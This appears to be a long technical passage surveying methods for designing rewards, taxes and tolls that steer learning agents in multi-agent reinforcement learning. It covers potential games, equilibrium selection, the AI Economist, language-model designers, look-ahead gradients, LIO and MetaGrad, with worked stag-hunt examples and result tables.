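Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, use this loop for Markov potential games, in which step 2 has a good chance of finishing. In such a game, a single function $\Psi$ tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy alone, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as $\Psi$:

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Psi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Psi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

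($\Psi$ is unrelated to the potentials used in reward shaping.) Agents that each pursue their own reward are then, in effect, all trying to increase $\Psi$. The stag hunt is a potential game, with $\Psi = 1$ if both agents hunt, 2 if both gather and 0 otherwise.

The designer adds a modifier $\Theta(s,a;w)$ to the agents' rewards. Mguni and colleagues show that the new game still has a potential by adding $\Theta$ to the old potential. This step requires every agent to receive the same modifier, so that a deviation changes the deviating agent's reward and the new potential by the same amount. If the modifiers differ between agents, the new game may have no potential. Suppose the designer in the stag hunt adds 10 to the first agent's reward whenever the two choose the same action, and 10 to the second agent's reward whenever they choose differently. The first agent now always wants to match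 and the second always wants to differ, so no pair of definite actions is stable. Every finite potential game has at least one such stable pair, so this game has no potential, and learners could keep switching actions forever in step 2.

The convergence guarantee thus covers a common bonus but not personalised payments in general, although some are harmless. In a one-shot potential game, a subsidy that depends only on the agent's own action preserves the potential. A road toll that depends only on the number of drivers on the road also preserves it, provided each driver takes a single route, because the toll acts like extra delay.

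For the outer loop, Mguni and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which needs relatively few evaluations. It maintains a probability distribution over possible score functions, updates it after each training run, and then tries the $w$ with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far. To simulate the agents, the designer must know their original rewards at least approximately, but it does not need a formula for its own score.

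One experiment applied the method to road traffic. In Braess's paradox, a shortcut makes everyone slower because all the drivers take it. On a four-junction network, the method found a toll on the middle road that spread the traffic evenly. A larger network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads, represented part of London. Travel time on each road was a fixed unit plus a delay that grew ever more steeply with traffic, and the designer's score penalised uneven traffic on a chosen set of roads. After 150 evaluations, the designer had chosen three roads to toll. The plotted training runs last 6,000 iterations, so 150 runs of that length would take 900,000. Mguni and colleagues report a significant rise in welfare over the same network without tolls.

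In the other experiment, 2,000 agents choose where to stand on a plane. Each wants to be near an attractive point but away from crowds, as in the bar problem, and loses reward by moving. The designer wants the crowd to take a particular shape and measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the one-shot version, Mguni and colleagues brought the divergence almost to zero within about 200 evaluations. In a second version, the desired shape changed over three time steps, and the search ran for about 400 evaluations. Simulating 2,000 agents was feasible because each reacted to the density of the crowd rather than to other agents individually.

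### When one set of payments has several equilibria

If $N(w)$ contains several joint policies, $w$ alone does not determine the score. The designer has to assume something about which equilibrium the agents will reach. An optimistic designer assumes the best one for its own purposes, and a pessimistic designer assumes the worst:

$$V_{\text{opt}}(w) = \max_{\pi \in N(w)} J(w,\pi), \qquad V_{\text{pess}}(w) = \min_{\pi \in N(w)} J(w,\pi).$$

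In the stag hunt, let $w$ be a flat subsidy $u \ge 0$ that each agent receives whenever it hunts, let $G$ be welfare and set $\lambda = 1$. The score is $10 - 2u$ if both hunt and 4 if both gather. Mutual hunting is an equilibrium even without a subsidy, so the optimistic designer picks $u = 0$ and expects a score of 10. Since this leaves the rewards unchanged, seven ninths of all starting points still lead to gathering under plain gradient steps.

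Mutual gathering remains an equilibrium for every $u \le 2$, so the pessimistic designer cannot count on a score above 4 with these subsidies. Just above 2, hunting becomes dominant and the score jumps to slightly less than 6. The designer then pays just over 4 per round for as long as the subsidy is offered. Paying only lone hunters would avoid this cost. Strictly speaking, the pessimistic designer has no best choice, because $u = 2$ is too small and any larger subsidy could be reduced slightly and still work.

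This jump also contradicts the claim in *Coordinating the Crowd* that the set of equilibria changes continuously with $w$. Mguni and colleagues use this claim to justify the search and to prove that an optimal $w$ exists. The subsidised stag hunt is a potential game for every $u$, yet one of its equilibria disappears as $u$ passes 2. Bayesian optimisation can still work on such a problem, but a small change in payments may have a large effect on the outcome.

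A designer who simulates learning agents makes a third kind of assumption, often without stating it. Mguni and colleagues restart the agents' policies for every candidate $w$, so the starting point and the learning rule select the equilibrium. Agents that both start by hunting with probability $q$ drift towards hunting if $q > (2-u)/3$. The subsidy that looks sufficient therefore depends on $q$:

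| Assumption about the agents | Subsidy must exceed | Paid per round once both hunt |
|---|---|---|
| They reach the best equilibrium | No subsidy needed | 0 |
| They start with a 50% chance of hunting | 0.5 | Just over 1 |
| They start with a 20% chance of hunting | 1.4 | Just over 2.8 |
| They may reach the worst equilibrium | 2 | Just over 4 |

Mguni and colleagues also suggest using the outer loop to find a shaping potential that leads the learners to the best of the original equilibria.

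The problem can arise even with a single agent, if two of its policies are equally good for it. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with an agent on a 4 × 4 grid, where one goal is worth 3 and another is worth 2. The designer can add a reward of at most 1 to a square on the way to the second goal, and scores 1 if the agent visits that square. With the full reward in place, both routes are worth 3 to the agent, so the designer's optimistic value is 1 and its pessimistic value is 0. A slightly larger budget would break the tie. But in the stag hunt both equilibria are strict, so making the target slightly more attractive does not remove the other one.

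### A neural network in place of the inner loop

In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) replace the training of simulated agents with a neural network that takes the payoffs of a one-shot game and outputs an equilibrium. Once trained, this "equilibrium block" runs almost instantly and can be reused for different design problems.

The block does not compute Nash equilibria, which are hard to find and can appear or vanish as the payments change. It computes correlated equilibria. These are probability distributions $\sigma$ over joint actions such that an agent that is privately told its part of the drawn action has no reason to do anything else, as with the recommendations in the game of chicken. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent can only decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it. Both kinds form a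 convex set, so there is exactly one with the greatest entropy,

$$H(\sigma) = -\sum_a \sigma(a) \log \sigma(a),$$

meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. Thoma and colleagues always select this equilibrium. They also let agents forgo gains of up to 0.01, which ensures that the selected equilibrium has a derivative with respect to the payments almost everywhere.

With a derivative, the outer loop no longer has to guess. A second network, with weights $w$, reads a description of the game and proposes payments $F$. The training signal for its weights is

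$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial F} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \sigma}\,\frac{d\sigma}{dF} \right) \frac{dF}{dw}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of the payments on the score, and the second is their effect through the agents' behaviour. The block supplies $d\sigma/dF$ and stays fixed. Once trained, a single payment network handles all two-agent games of its type with up to 16 actions per agent.

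The maximum-entropy rule gives a unique answer, but that answer need not match what learners will do. In the stag hunt without a subsidy, ignoring the small tolerance, the rule predicts that both agents hunt 37% of the time. With a subsidy of 1, the prediction falls to 26%. As the subsidy grows, an agent told to gather must be more confident that its partner is gathering too, so the rule has to put more weight on mutual gathering. The prediction becomes 100% only when $u$ exceeds 2. A designer who followed the derivative from $u = 0$ would conclude that subsidies discourage hunting, although they encourage gradient learners to hunt.

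Thoma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, contract design, the designer sees only an outcome and pays the agents based on it. In the second, the network must set payoffs so that the selected equilibrium matches a randomly drawn target. In the third, agents choose machines for their jobs, and the designer sets taxes so that the last machine finishes sooner. The table compares the results as calculated by the block and by an exact equilibrium solver.

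| Task | Equilibrium | According to the block | According to the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain in the designer's payoff | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Matching a target: divergence (0.400 for uniform play) | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
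| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 | −0.050 |

Every result is worse under the exact solver than under the block. With correlated equilibria, 48% of the contracts left the designer worse off than offering nothing, whereas the block predicted 21%. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the payment network exploits the block's errors, and suggest training the block further on the games this network produces. Any search against an imperfect model of the agents carries this risk, because it favours payments whose value the model overestimates.

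### Treating a large population as one crowd

The equilibrium block needs the full payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents $N$. Corecco and colleagues avoid this for large populations of interchangeable agents by replacing the other agents with their distribution over states and actions. In this mean-field game, a single policy describes every agent, and the size of the problem does not depend on $N$.

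The approximation works because chance variations average out in a large crowd. If each agent independently stands at a given spot with probability one half, the share of agents there has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for $N = 100$ and 0.5 points for $N = 10{,}000$. Corecco and colleagues prove bounds that shrink at the same rate for games whose rewards and transitions change smoothly with the crowd. If all $N$ agents use the mean-field equilibrium policy, no agent can gain more than an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ by deviating, and the designer's score falls short of its predicted value by at most the same order.

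Corecco and colleagues' algorithm finds the equilibrium by starting from a fixed policy and repeatedly shifting probability towards actions with higher expected future reward. It then differentiates the final score through all these steps to learn how to change $w$. They explicitly set aside the possibility of several equilibria. If there are several, the starting policy again determines which one the designer plans for.

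Storing every step to compute the derivative would take a lot of memory. The algorithm stores only some steps and recomputes the rest as it works backward, so memory grows with the square root of the number of steps. In an auction with 25 rounds, this reduced memory use from 16,960 to 826 MiB at about the same speed. With 50 rounds, the ordinary method did not fit on a single H100 graphics processor, while the algorithm needed 1,076 MiB.

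In one test, people on a beach want to be near a bar in the middle but away from crowded spots. They can move left, move right or stay. The designer charges between 0 and 0.5 for each spot, which changes only the rewards, and the algorithm found prices that spread the crowd out. In the other tests, the designer runs a series of auctions and sets both the prices and the number of goods sold in each round, so it also changes the rules. The learned auctions earned substantially more than auctions in which winners pay their bids. With about 100 bidders, revenue was already very close to the mean-field prediction.

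### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, trained the agents and the designer at the same time instead of retraining the agents for every candidate. In their small simulated economy, four agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The agents differ in skill, and working lowers their reward. The designer sets the tax rates for seven income brackets in each of ten tax periods, and the revenue is divided equally among the agents. Taxes mainly work by changing the agents' rewards, though they also change how many coins the agents have to trade with.

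Training the agents and the designer together is unstable because each keeps changing the other's problem. Early in training, random high taxes can also make every kind of work look pointless to the agents. Zheng and colleagues therefore first trained the agents without taxes, then introduced taxes capped at 10% and raised the cap to 100% over the first 54 million of 400 million training steps. They also rewarded the designer for varying its choices. In Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), a revised study under the same main title, the agents faced highly random tax rates before the designer began to learn. Since the agents could see the current rates, they learned to respond to a wide range of them, and the designer could then try new rates without waiting for the agents to learn from scratch.

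The designer's score in the 2020 study was equality multiplied by productivity. The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the next best option, a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Compared with no taxes, equality rose by 47% and productivity fell by 11%. The agents also learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes from one period to the next.

In the 2021 study's one-step economy with 100 agents, where Saez's formula is optimal, the learned taxes were almost the same as the formula's. In the trading economy, the learned taxes raised the product of equality and productivity by 12% over the formula's taxes with four agents and by 8.6% with ten. On another measure, which gives more weight to the well-being of poorer agents, the gains were 8% and 2%.

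Zheng and colleagues trace part of the advantage to interactions between agents. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to taxes does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the second-highest bracket also reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who never earned enough to pay it, because the most skilled agent built less and bought fewer materials from them. The responsiveness of income to taxes was about 0.87 by a standard statistical estimate, but the formula worked best when the designer entered a value of about 3.

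### Language models as designers

The AI Economist's designer uses a neural network to set tax rates based on observations of the economy. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced all of the network's inputs with a fixed list of ones, and it performed just as well. Constant tax rates were evidently good enough in this economy, so the designer could search for a few tax rates directly instead of training a network to produce them.

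A language model with fixed weights runs the search. Its prompt describes the situation and lists the payments tried so far, the resulting scores and some observations of what happened. The model proposes the next payments, the simulated agents train until their behavior settles, and the new result goes into the prompt.

The tests used three partially observable games. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many, and the designer reduces the reward for heavy picking. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. Each cleaning action lowers an agent's reward by 1, while an apple adds only 0.1. The designer can raise or lower the rewards for picking, cleaning and everything else. In Escape Room, two of five agents must hold a lever, which lowers their own reward, so that the others can leave through a door. The table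 shows how many steps of play each method needed to evaluate reward changes, and the designer's final score. Two of the methods are simple search rules. Epsilon-greedy usually repeats the best reward changes found so far and occasionally tries others. UCB tries every option once and then favours those that have done well or that it has rarely tried.

| Method | Harvest: steps, score | Clean Up: steps, score | Escape Room: steps, score |
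|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36,000; 46.4 | 90,000; 35.6 | 32; 25.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51,000; 44.4 | 89,000; 39.2 | 34; 24.4 |
| AI Economist | 984,000; 44.7 | 2,465,000; 43.9 | 5,050; 23.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 587,000; 44.0 | 2,003,000; 38.2 | 4,840; 24.0 |
| UCB | 1,574,000; 47.5 | Did not converge; 25.9 | 4,301; 26.4 |

These counts exclude the play agents needed to adapt to each new set of payments, but Gasztowtt and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they included it. The language models needed far fewer attempts, and they did worse without a description of the situation, so part of their advantage came from what they already knew. Their final scores were not always the best. In Clean Up, the AI Economist paid about 2.75 for cleaning, whereas Gemini often stopped at about 2.0. The language models tended to adjust earlier proposals only slightly and to avoid extreme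 payments, even where an extreme payment was right. Both language models were small and dated from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

### From simulated agents to real ones

All these methods choose payments that work on a model of the agents. The 2020 AI Economist study also tested its taxes on people, who played a version of the game for money on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Without any recalibration, the learned taxes balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's formula, so the 16% advantage from the simulation did not carry over. The taxes still worked reasonably well, and they did better than the formula on the measure that favours people with low incomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding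 only through actions that the simulation allows. If simulated workers cannot emigrate, for example, the simulation misses that response to high taxes.

Small errors in the model of an agent are easier to guard against than a wrong prediction of the equilibrium. For a single agent that sees the state, Wu and colleagues look for payments that leave a margin, so that the desired policy stays optimal even if the agent perceives the payments slightly differently. They also bound the loss from an agent that acts somewhat randomly. If $\tau$ measures the randomness, $b$ is the gap in reward between the agent's best policies and the next best deterministic one, and $|A|$ is the number of actions, the designer keeps at least a fraction

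$$1 - \frac{2\tau \log |A|}{b(1-\gamma)}$$

of its predicted score. For $\tau = 0.01$, $b = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and five actions, that is 68%. Such a margin does not help if real agents start from different habits. In the stag hunt, a subsidy of 0.6 works on simulated agents that start with a 50% chance of hunting and fails on real ones that start at 20%.

The methods also differ in what they let the agents and the designer observe.

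| Method | What the agents observe | What the designer observes |
|---|---|---|
| Mguni and colleagues | The full state and their own modified rewards | Its score for each $w$; it also needs the agents' original rewards |
| Thoma and colleagues | Their recommended action in a one-shot game | The full description of the game |
| Corecco and colleagues | Their own state | The distribution of the crowd; in auctions, the bids but not what the goods are worth to each bidder |
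| Zheng and colleagues | Part of the world, their own skill and the tax rates, with a memory of the past | The map, positions, incomes and resources, but not skills |
| Gasztowtt and colleagues | Part of the world | Scores and a summary of earlier episodes |

A designer can still use the search loop when states are hidden, because simulated agents can learn policies that depend on their histories. But the convergence guarantee of Mguni and colleagues assumes that agents see the state. A simulator also gives the designer information that may be unavailable in the real system. The search could find an excellent payment based on a worker's skill or a driver's destination, but the payment is useful only if the designer can observe the skill or destination in practice.

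## Learning rewards by anticipating how agents will update

Adjusting the agents' rewards while they are still learning takes less computation than retraining them for every candidate reward scheme. Making the designer a reinforcement learner too usually fails, because it repeats whichever rewards coincided with high scores, but a reward changes the agents' behaviour only after they have learned from it.

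Suppose the designer draws a payment rule $F$ at random at the start of each episode, from a distribution $\pi_w$ with adjustable parameters $w$. Let $G$ be welfare in that episode. The ordinary policy gradient moves $w$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[G \, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(F)\right].$$

The agents play the episode with policies they already had. If they don't see the payments during play, $G$ is independent of $F$, and the expression becomes $\mathbb{E}[G] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(F)]$, which is zero because the second factor is always zero. If paying also has a cost, the designer can learn only from that cost, so it learns to pay nothing. The AI Economist avoided part of this problem because its agents could see the current tax rates and respond within the same episode.

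In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) make the same point with a two-agent version of the Escape Room game, in which leaving earns a reward of 10 and pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1. If the first agent gave the second a reward of 2 for pulling the lever, both would benefit. But the second agent may need many episodes to learn from such rewards, and until then the first agent gets no sign that giving them helps.

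### The look-ahead gradient

Baumann and colleagues solve this by having the designer calculate how a payment will change the agents' next update. They adapted the idea from Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which one player accounts for its opponent's next learning step for its own benefit.

Let $P_i(\theta, w)$ be the payments agent $i$ can expect when the agents' policies have parameters $\theta$. A policy-gradient learner with step size $\eta$ now follows the sum of these payments and its original reward $J_i$:

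$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_i} \left[ J_i(\theta) + P_i(\theta, w) \right].$$

Welfare $W(\theta) = \sum_i J_i(\theta)$ does not depend directly on $w$. Welfare after the update does, because $w$ affects $\Delta\theta_i$. If the steps are small, a first-order expansion gives

$$W(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx W(\theta) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_i} W(\theta).$$

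Differentiating with respect to $w$ removes every term without a payment in it and leaves the look-ahead gradient:

$$\nabla_w W(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \sum_i \eta \left( \nabla_w \nabla_{\theta_i} P_i \right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_i} W.$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta_i} W$ is the direction in which moving agent $i$'s policy would raise welfare. The other factor measures how a small change in the designer's parameters would alter the agent's update. The designer therefore increases the payments that push agents in directions that raise welfare.

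In the stag hunt used so far, let the agents hunt with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and let the designer give each of them a bonus $u$ for hunting. Welfare is $4 + 6pq$. Raising $u$ by 1 adds the learning rate $\eta$ to each agent's next step, so welfare after the step rises by about $\eta \cdot 6q + \eta \cdot 6p = 6\eta(p+q)$. This increase is positive whenever either agent sometimes hunts, so the designer raises the bonus in those cases.

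If both agents always gather, the gradient is zero. Welfare would stay at 4 if only one agent switched to hunting, and the first-order expansion includes only the separate effect of each agent's change. It omits the gain of 6 from both agents switching together.

### Cooperation in three small games

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on two agents that each had one adjustable number, which set the agent's probability of cooperating and started it at 25%. In every game, each agent got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector got 4 and the cooperator 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in chicken, and 2 and 0 in the stag hunt. The designer could add or subtract up to 3 from each agent's reward and faced a small penalty for large payments. The table shows the average probability of mutual cooperation in ten runs of 4,000 episodes.

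| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No designer | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Designer with exact values | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after switching the designer off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Designer that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Designer with values estimated from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The games differ after the designer stops making payments because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. Both agents in that game were far above the threshold for cooperating, which is one half with these payoffs, so they continued to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, they went back to defecting. In chicken, an agent gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator, but its partner then does better by continuing to cooperate, so welfare fell only from about 6.0 to 5.7.

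The designer did not need to keep giving large rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. It rewarded cooperation at first, then fined defection and stopped rewarding mutual cooperation, and the amount it handed out per round approached zero. A bonus for cooperating and an equal fine for defecting create the same incentive, but the designer is penalized for both, so its penalty is smaller if it uses bonuses while cooperation is rare and fines once cooperation is common.

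Redistribution worked worst in the stag hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the designer there needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive for both agents at once, which it cannot do by moving reward from one to the other. The ten runs averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points, which is consistent with seven runs succeeding almost completely and three failing completely.

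The last row of the table is most relevant to larger games, where nobody can calculate expected rewards exactly, so the designer has to estimate both factors of the look-ahead gradient from observed play. With these noisy estimates, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. In the stag hunt the agents still cooperated, but the average payment rose from 0.45 to 4.89. Badly chosen payments may disrupt cooperation less in the stag hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there.

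The method also produced high levels of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with ten agents.

### Agents that pay one another

Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), the method of Yang and colleagues, has no central designer. Each agent has a policy and a separate incentive function, which takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and returns a non-negative payment for each of them. Recipients cannot refuse. LIO measures the effect of a payment in a second episode:

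1. All agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using its original reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own original reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

If $w_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function and $\hat\theta_j$ are agent $j$'s parameters after the update, the gradient of agent $i$'s reward in the second episode is

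$$\nabla_{w_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( \nabla_{w_i} \hat\theta_j \right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i.$$

The two factors correspond to those in the look-ahead gradient, but the second comes from play after the agents have actually changed, and the aim is to increase agent $i$'s own reward instead of welfare. Yang and colleagues also tried using a single episode for both purposes. The results varied more, and the agent giving rewards earned less and gave more than necessary.

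In the two-agent Escape Room, the best possible total reward is 9, because one agent earns 10 and the other loses 1. With three agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the best total is 8. LIO came close to both totals in 20 runs each. Ordinary policy-gradient agents ended with negative totals. Agents that learned through standard reinforcement learning to give rewards as an ordinary action succeeded only in some runs.

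Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. An agent always gets 2 more when its partner cooperates, so each agent keeps raising the reward it gives for cooperation and lowering the reward it gives for defection. Once the difference exceeds 1, the recipient does better by cooperating. Neither the proof nor the experiment subtracts the rewards an agent gives from its own. Giving them could still be worthwhile if they were subtracted, since a reward of just over 1 would gain the giver 2.

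An agent that rewards others for its own benefit does not necessarily help the group. When one LIO agent played the dilemma against an ordinary learner, the learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. Their combined reward was close to −3, whereas mutual cooperation would have given −2. In a one-sided version of Escape Room, the recipient pulled the lever even though its average reward was below zero, including the incentives it received. Early in training, the incentives had taught it to pull the lever. As it explored less, it no longer discovered that staying put would be better, so the other agent could let the incentives fall below the penalty for pulling the lever.

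The Cleanup experiments used a version of the orchard-and-river game in which cleaning carries no direct penalty, but an agent has to leave the apples to do it. Both agents see the entire map, so the difficulty comes from their conflicting interests and from not knowing each other's policies. In five runs on each of two maps (7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares), one LIO agent in each pair cleaned while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pairs collected far more apples than ordinary learners and nearly as many as a pair trained centrally on their joint reward.

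The rewards the apple picker gave its partner could also become less accurate over time. At several points during training, the picker rewarded successful cleaning much more than cleaning attempts that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. By then its partner rarely missed, so the picker had few examples to help it keep learning the difference.

### A central designer in larger games

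*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has a central designer use the two-episode procedure to maximise a score for the whole group. The method, MetaGrad, is named after the meta-gradient, a gradient that passes through another learner's update. The designer updates its incentives after every update by the agents. To save time, the method uses each episode both to measure the effect of the last incentives and to provide the data for the agents' next update.

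MetaGrad was tested on larger versions of Escape Room, with incentives between 0 and 2. With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the other three leave and earn 30 in total. The two at the lever lose 2 between them and need just over 2 in combined incentives, so the designer's best possible score is about 26. With ten agents, five of them at the lever, the best score is about 40. MetaGrad reached both scores. A designer trained by standard reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the designer's settings.

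On a 7 × 7 Cleanup map that both agents could again see in full, MetaGrad rewarded one agent for cleaning while the other picked apples, and welfare was high. With the reinforcement-learning designer, the agents cleaned occasionally but immediately competed for any apples that appeared.

The third test used a smaller version of the AI Economist's economy, where agents actually had a partial view, an 11 × 11 window of a 15 × 15 map. The score again combined equality and productivity. Across four runs without preliminary training, MetaGrad's taxes scored higher than both the reinforcement-learning designer's taxes and US federal tax rates. They produced less equality than the US rates but enough extra output to compensate, and the less skilled agents had higher incomes.

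The reinforcement-learning designer did much better here than in Escape Room. Yang and colleagues explain that agents in this economy earn something at any tax rate, so the designer's score always reflects their behaviour to some extent. In Escape Room, an incentive too small to offset the penalty for pulling the lever gives the designer no useful signal.

MetaGrad was less reliable when the agents had first been trained without taxes. In one of four such runs, the score collapsed after about 150,000 episodes. In another run, the designer failed to foresee a fall in output because it looked only one update ahead. By episode 1,300, it had introduced taxes that made incomes almost equal, which raised its score at once. The agents then learned that earning more was not worthwhile, and output fell until about episode 8,900. The designer later changed the taxes, and output recovered.

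Yang and colleagues also ran the look-ahead rule from Baumann and colleagues on the two-agent Escape Room. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became unstable, so they stopped the runs after 6,000 episodes.

### When the designer cannot see inside the agents

The exact versions of all three methods require access to the agents' policy parameters and updates. The designer may instead have to fit a model to what it sees the agents do. Given agent $i$'s past histories and actions, it can choose the parameters that make those actions most likely:

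$$\hat\theta_i = \arg\max_{\theta'} \sum_t \log \pi_{\theta'}(a_i^t \mid h_i^t).$$

It then calculates the update this imagined agent would make. Baumann and colleagues proposed the approach and left testing it to future work. Yang and colleagues tested it with LIO, and the agents solved both versions of Escape Room, though more slowly than with direct access.

Each agent still had to know the others' observations and rewards, which may not be available in a partially observable game. In the L/R example, an agent that always matches the hidden state chooses L and R equally often, so a designer that sees only its actions cannot distinguish it from an agent that flips a coin. Even if the designer inferred the agent's current policy perfectly, it would still not know the agent's step size or learning rule.

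Knowing an agent's reward would help the designer predict its next update. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) infers a single follower's reward from its behaviour and uses the estimate to calculate the leader's gradient.

In some games, the designer doesn't need a model of the agents. *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers one-shot games in which each agent chooses a number $x_i$ and pays a charge $p_i x_i$. The designer repeatedly raises each charge in proportion to how much a small increase in $x_i$ would harm the group. Suppose an agent's private cost is $\tfrac12(x-3)^2$, so it prefers $x = 3$, and the social cost is $\tfrac12(x-1)^2$, so the designer wants $x = 1$. The agent chooses $x = 3 - p$. The designer raises $p$ while $x$ is above 1 and stops at $p = 2$, without needing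 to know the agent's preferred number.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that this rule reaches the social optimum however the agents learn, as long as their learning approaches equilibrium. The designer must adjust the charges more slowly than the agents learn and keep the charges within a suitable region that it knows in advance. The proof also requires a unique equilibrium for every set of charges, which rules out games like the stag hunt.

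### Inferring hidden traits

Agents may respond differently to the same payment because of skills or preferences that the designer cannot see. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the designer infers these traits and uses them to simulate the population.

One neural network takes a completed episode and assigns traits to each agent. A second network, the social world model, uses these traits, the current observation and the designer's latest decision to predict what the designer will observe next. The two networks train together without labels for the true traits, so the traits they learn are whatever distinctions make the predictions more accurate. Since the full episode isn't available during play, a third network learns to estimate the same traits from what has happened so far. The designer learns from both real and simulated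 episodes, with these estimates as part of its input.

Only one of the three tests involved changing rewards. It used a version of the AI Economist's economy in which four agents with hidden skills learned while the designer set taxes. The new method achieved about the same productivity as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns without a model, and noticeably more equality. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which simulates the economy without inferring traits, raised equality, but productivity was much lower.

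In the other two tests, the designer changed the agents' surroundings by assigning agents to teams in one and choosing where to build facilities in the other. Zhang and colleagues report exact figures for a facility test with 32 agents, averaged over three runs. Dreamer is another method that learns a simulator.

| Method | Final reward | Training steps to reach a reward of 6.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Social world model | 6.62 | 274,667 |
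| Dreamer | 6.57 | 300,800 |
| PPO | 6.55 | 353,600 |
| MBPO | 6.43 | 433,600 |

The method's final reward exceeds Dreamer's by less than the standard deviation of 0.06 for each method. Its advantage in training steps is clearer, as it needed 9% fewer than Dreamer and 22% fewer than PPO. Training time per 100,000 steps grew from 0.91 hours with two agents to 5.25 hours with 32, and memory use grew from 538 to 5,104 MB.

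In the team test, the inferred traits largely matched the agents' real types, but they matched less closely when training included the later part of each episode. Late in an episode, the model could predict what would happen next from the agents' recent behaviour without identifying their types. It distinguished the types better when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on opening positions, which give few other clues.

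The underlying theory assumes that an agent's policy is fixed given its traits, so the world model predicts how each type of agent responds to a decision. Unlike the look-ahead gradient, it does not predict how agents will learn from that decision. If learning changes their responses, as in the tax test, the designer has to keep retraining the model on new play.

### Beyond the next update

A designer that looks only one update ahead undervalues payments. In the stag hunt example, each unit the designer spends on the hunting bonus raises welfare after the next update by only $6\eta$, or 0.06 for a step size of 0.01. A designer that compared this gain with the full cost would never pay, even if a few hundred rounds of payments would lead to permanent cooperation. The designer therefore has to give costs a very low weight; Baumann and colleagues used 0.0002. In LIO, too high a weight drove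 payments to zero before the agents had learned to respond, while charging nothing could lead to pointless spending.

Differentiating through a longer series of updates would give a better estimate of the benefit, but the calculation quickly becomes noisy and computationally demanding. Lu and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind could handle only seven updates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Recurrent memory also complicates the second derivatives, so Yang and colleagues left it out of the agents' policies in the AI Economist tests with preliminary training, although it is most useful to agents with a partial view.

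The model-free opponent shaping of Lu and colleagues avoids these derivatives. It treats each episode as one step of a larger game and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a strategy for 100 successive updates. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which got −2.14. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of learner, even though it had an exact model of how the learner updates. Both methods influence the other agent through their own actions rather than through payments, but the comparison shows how much looking further ahead can improve results.

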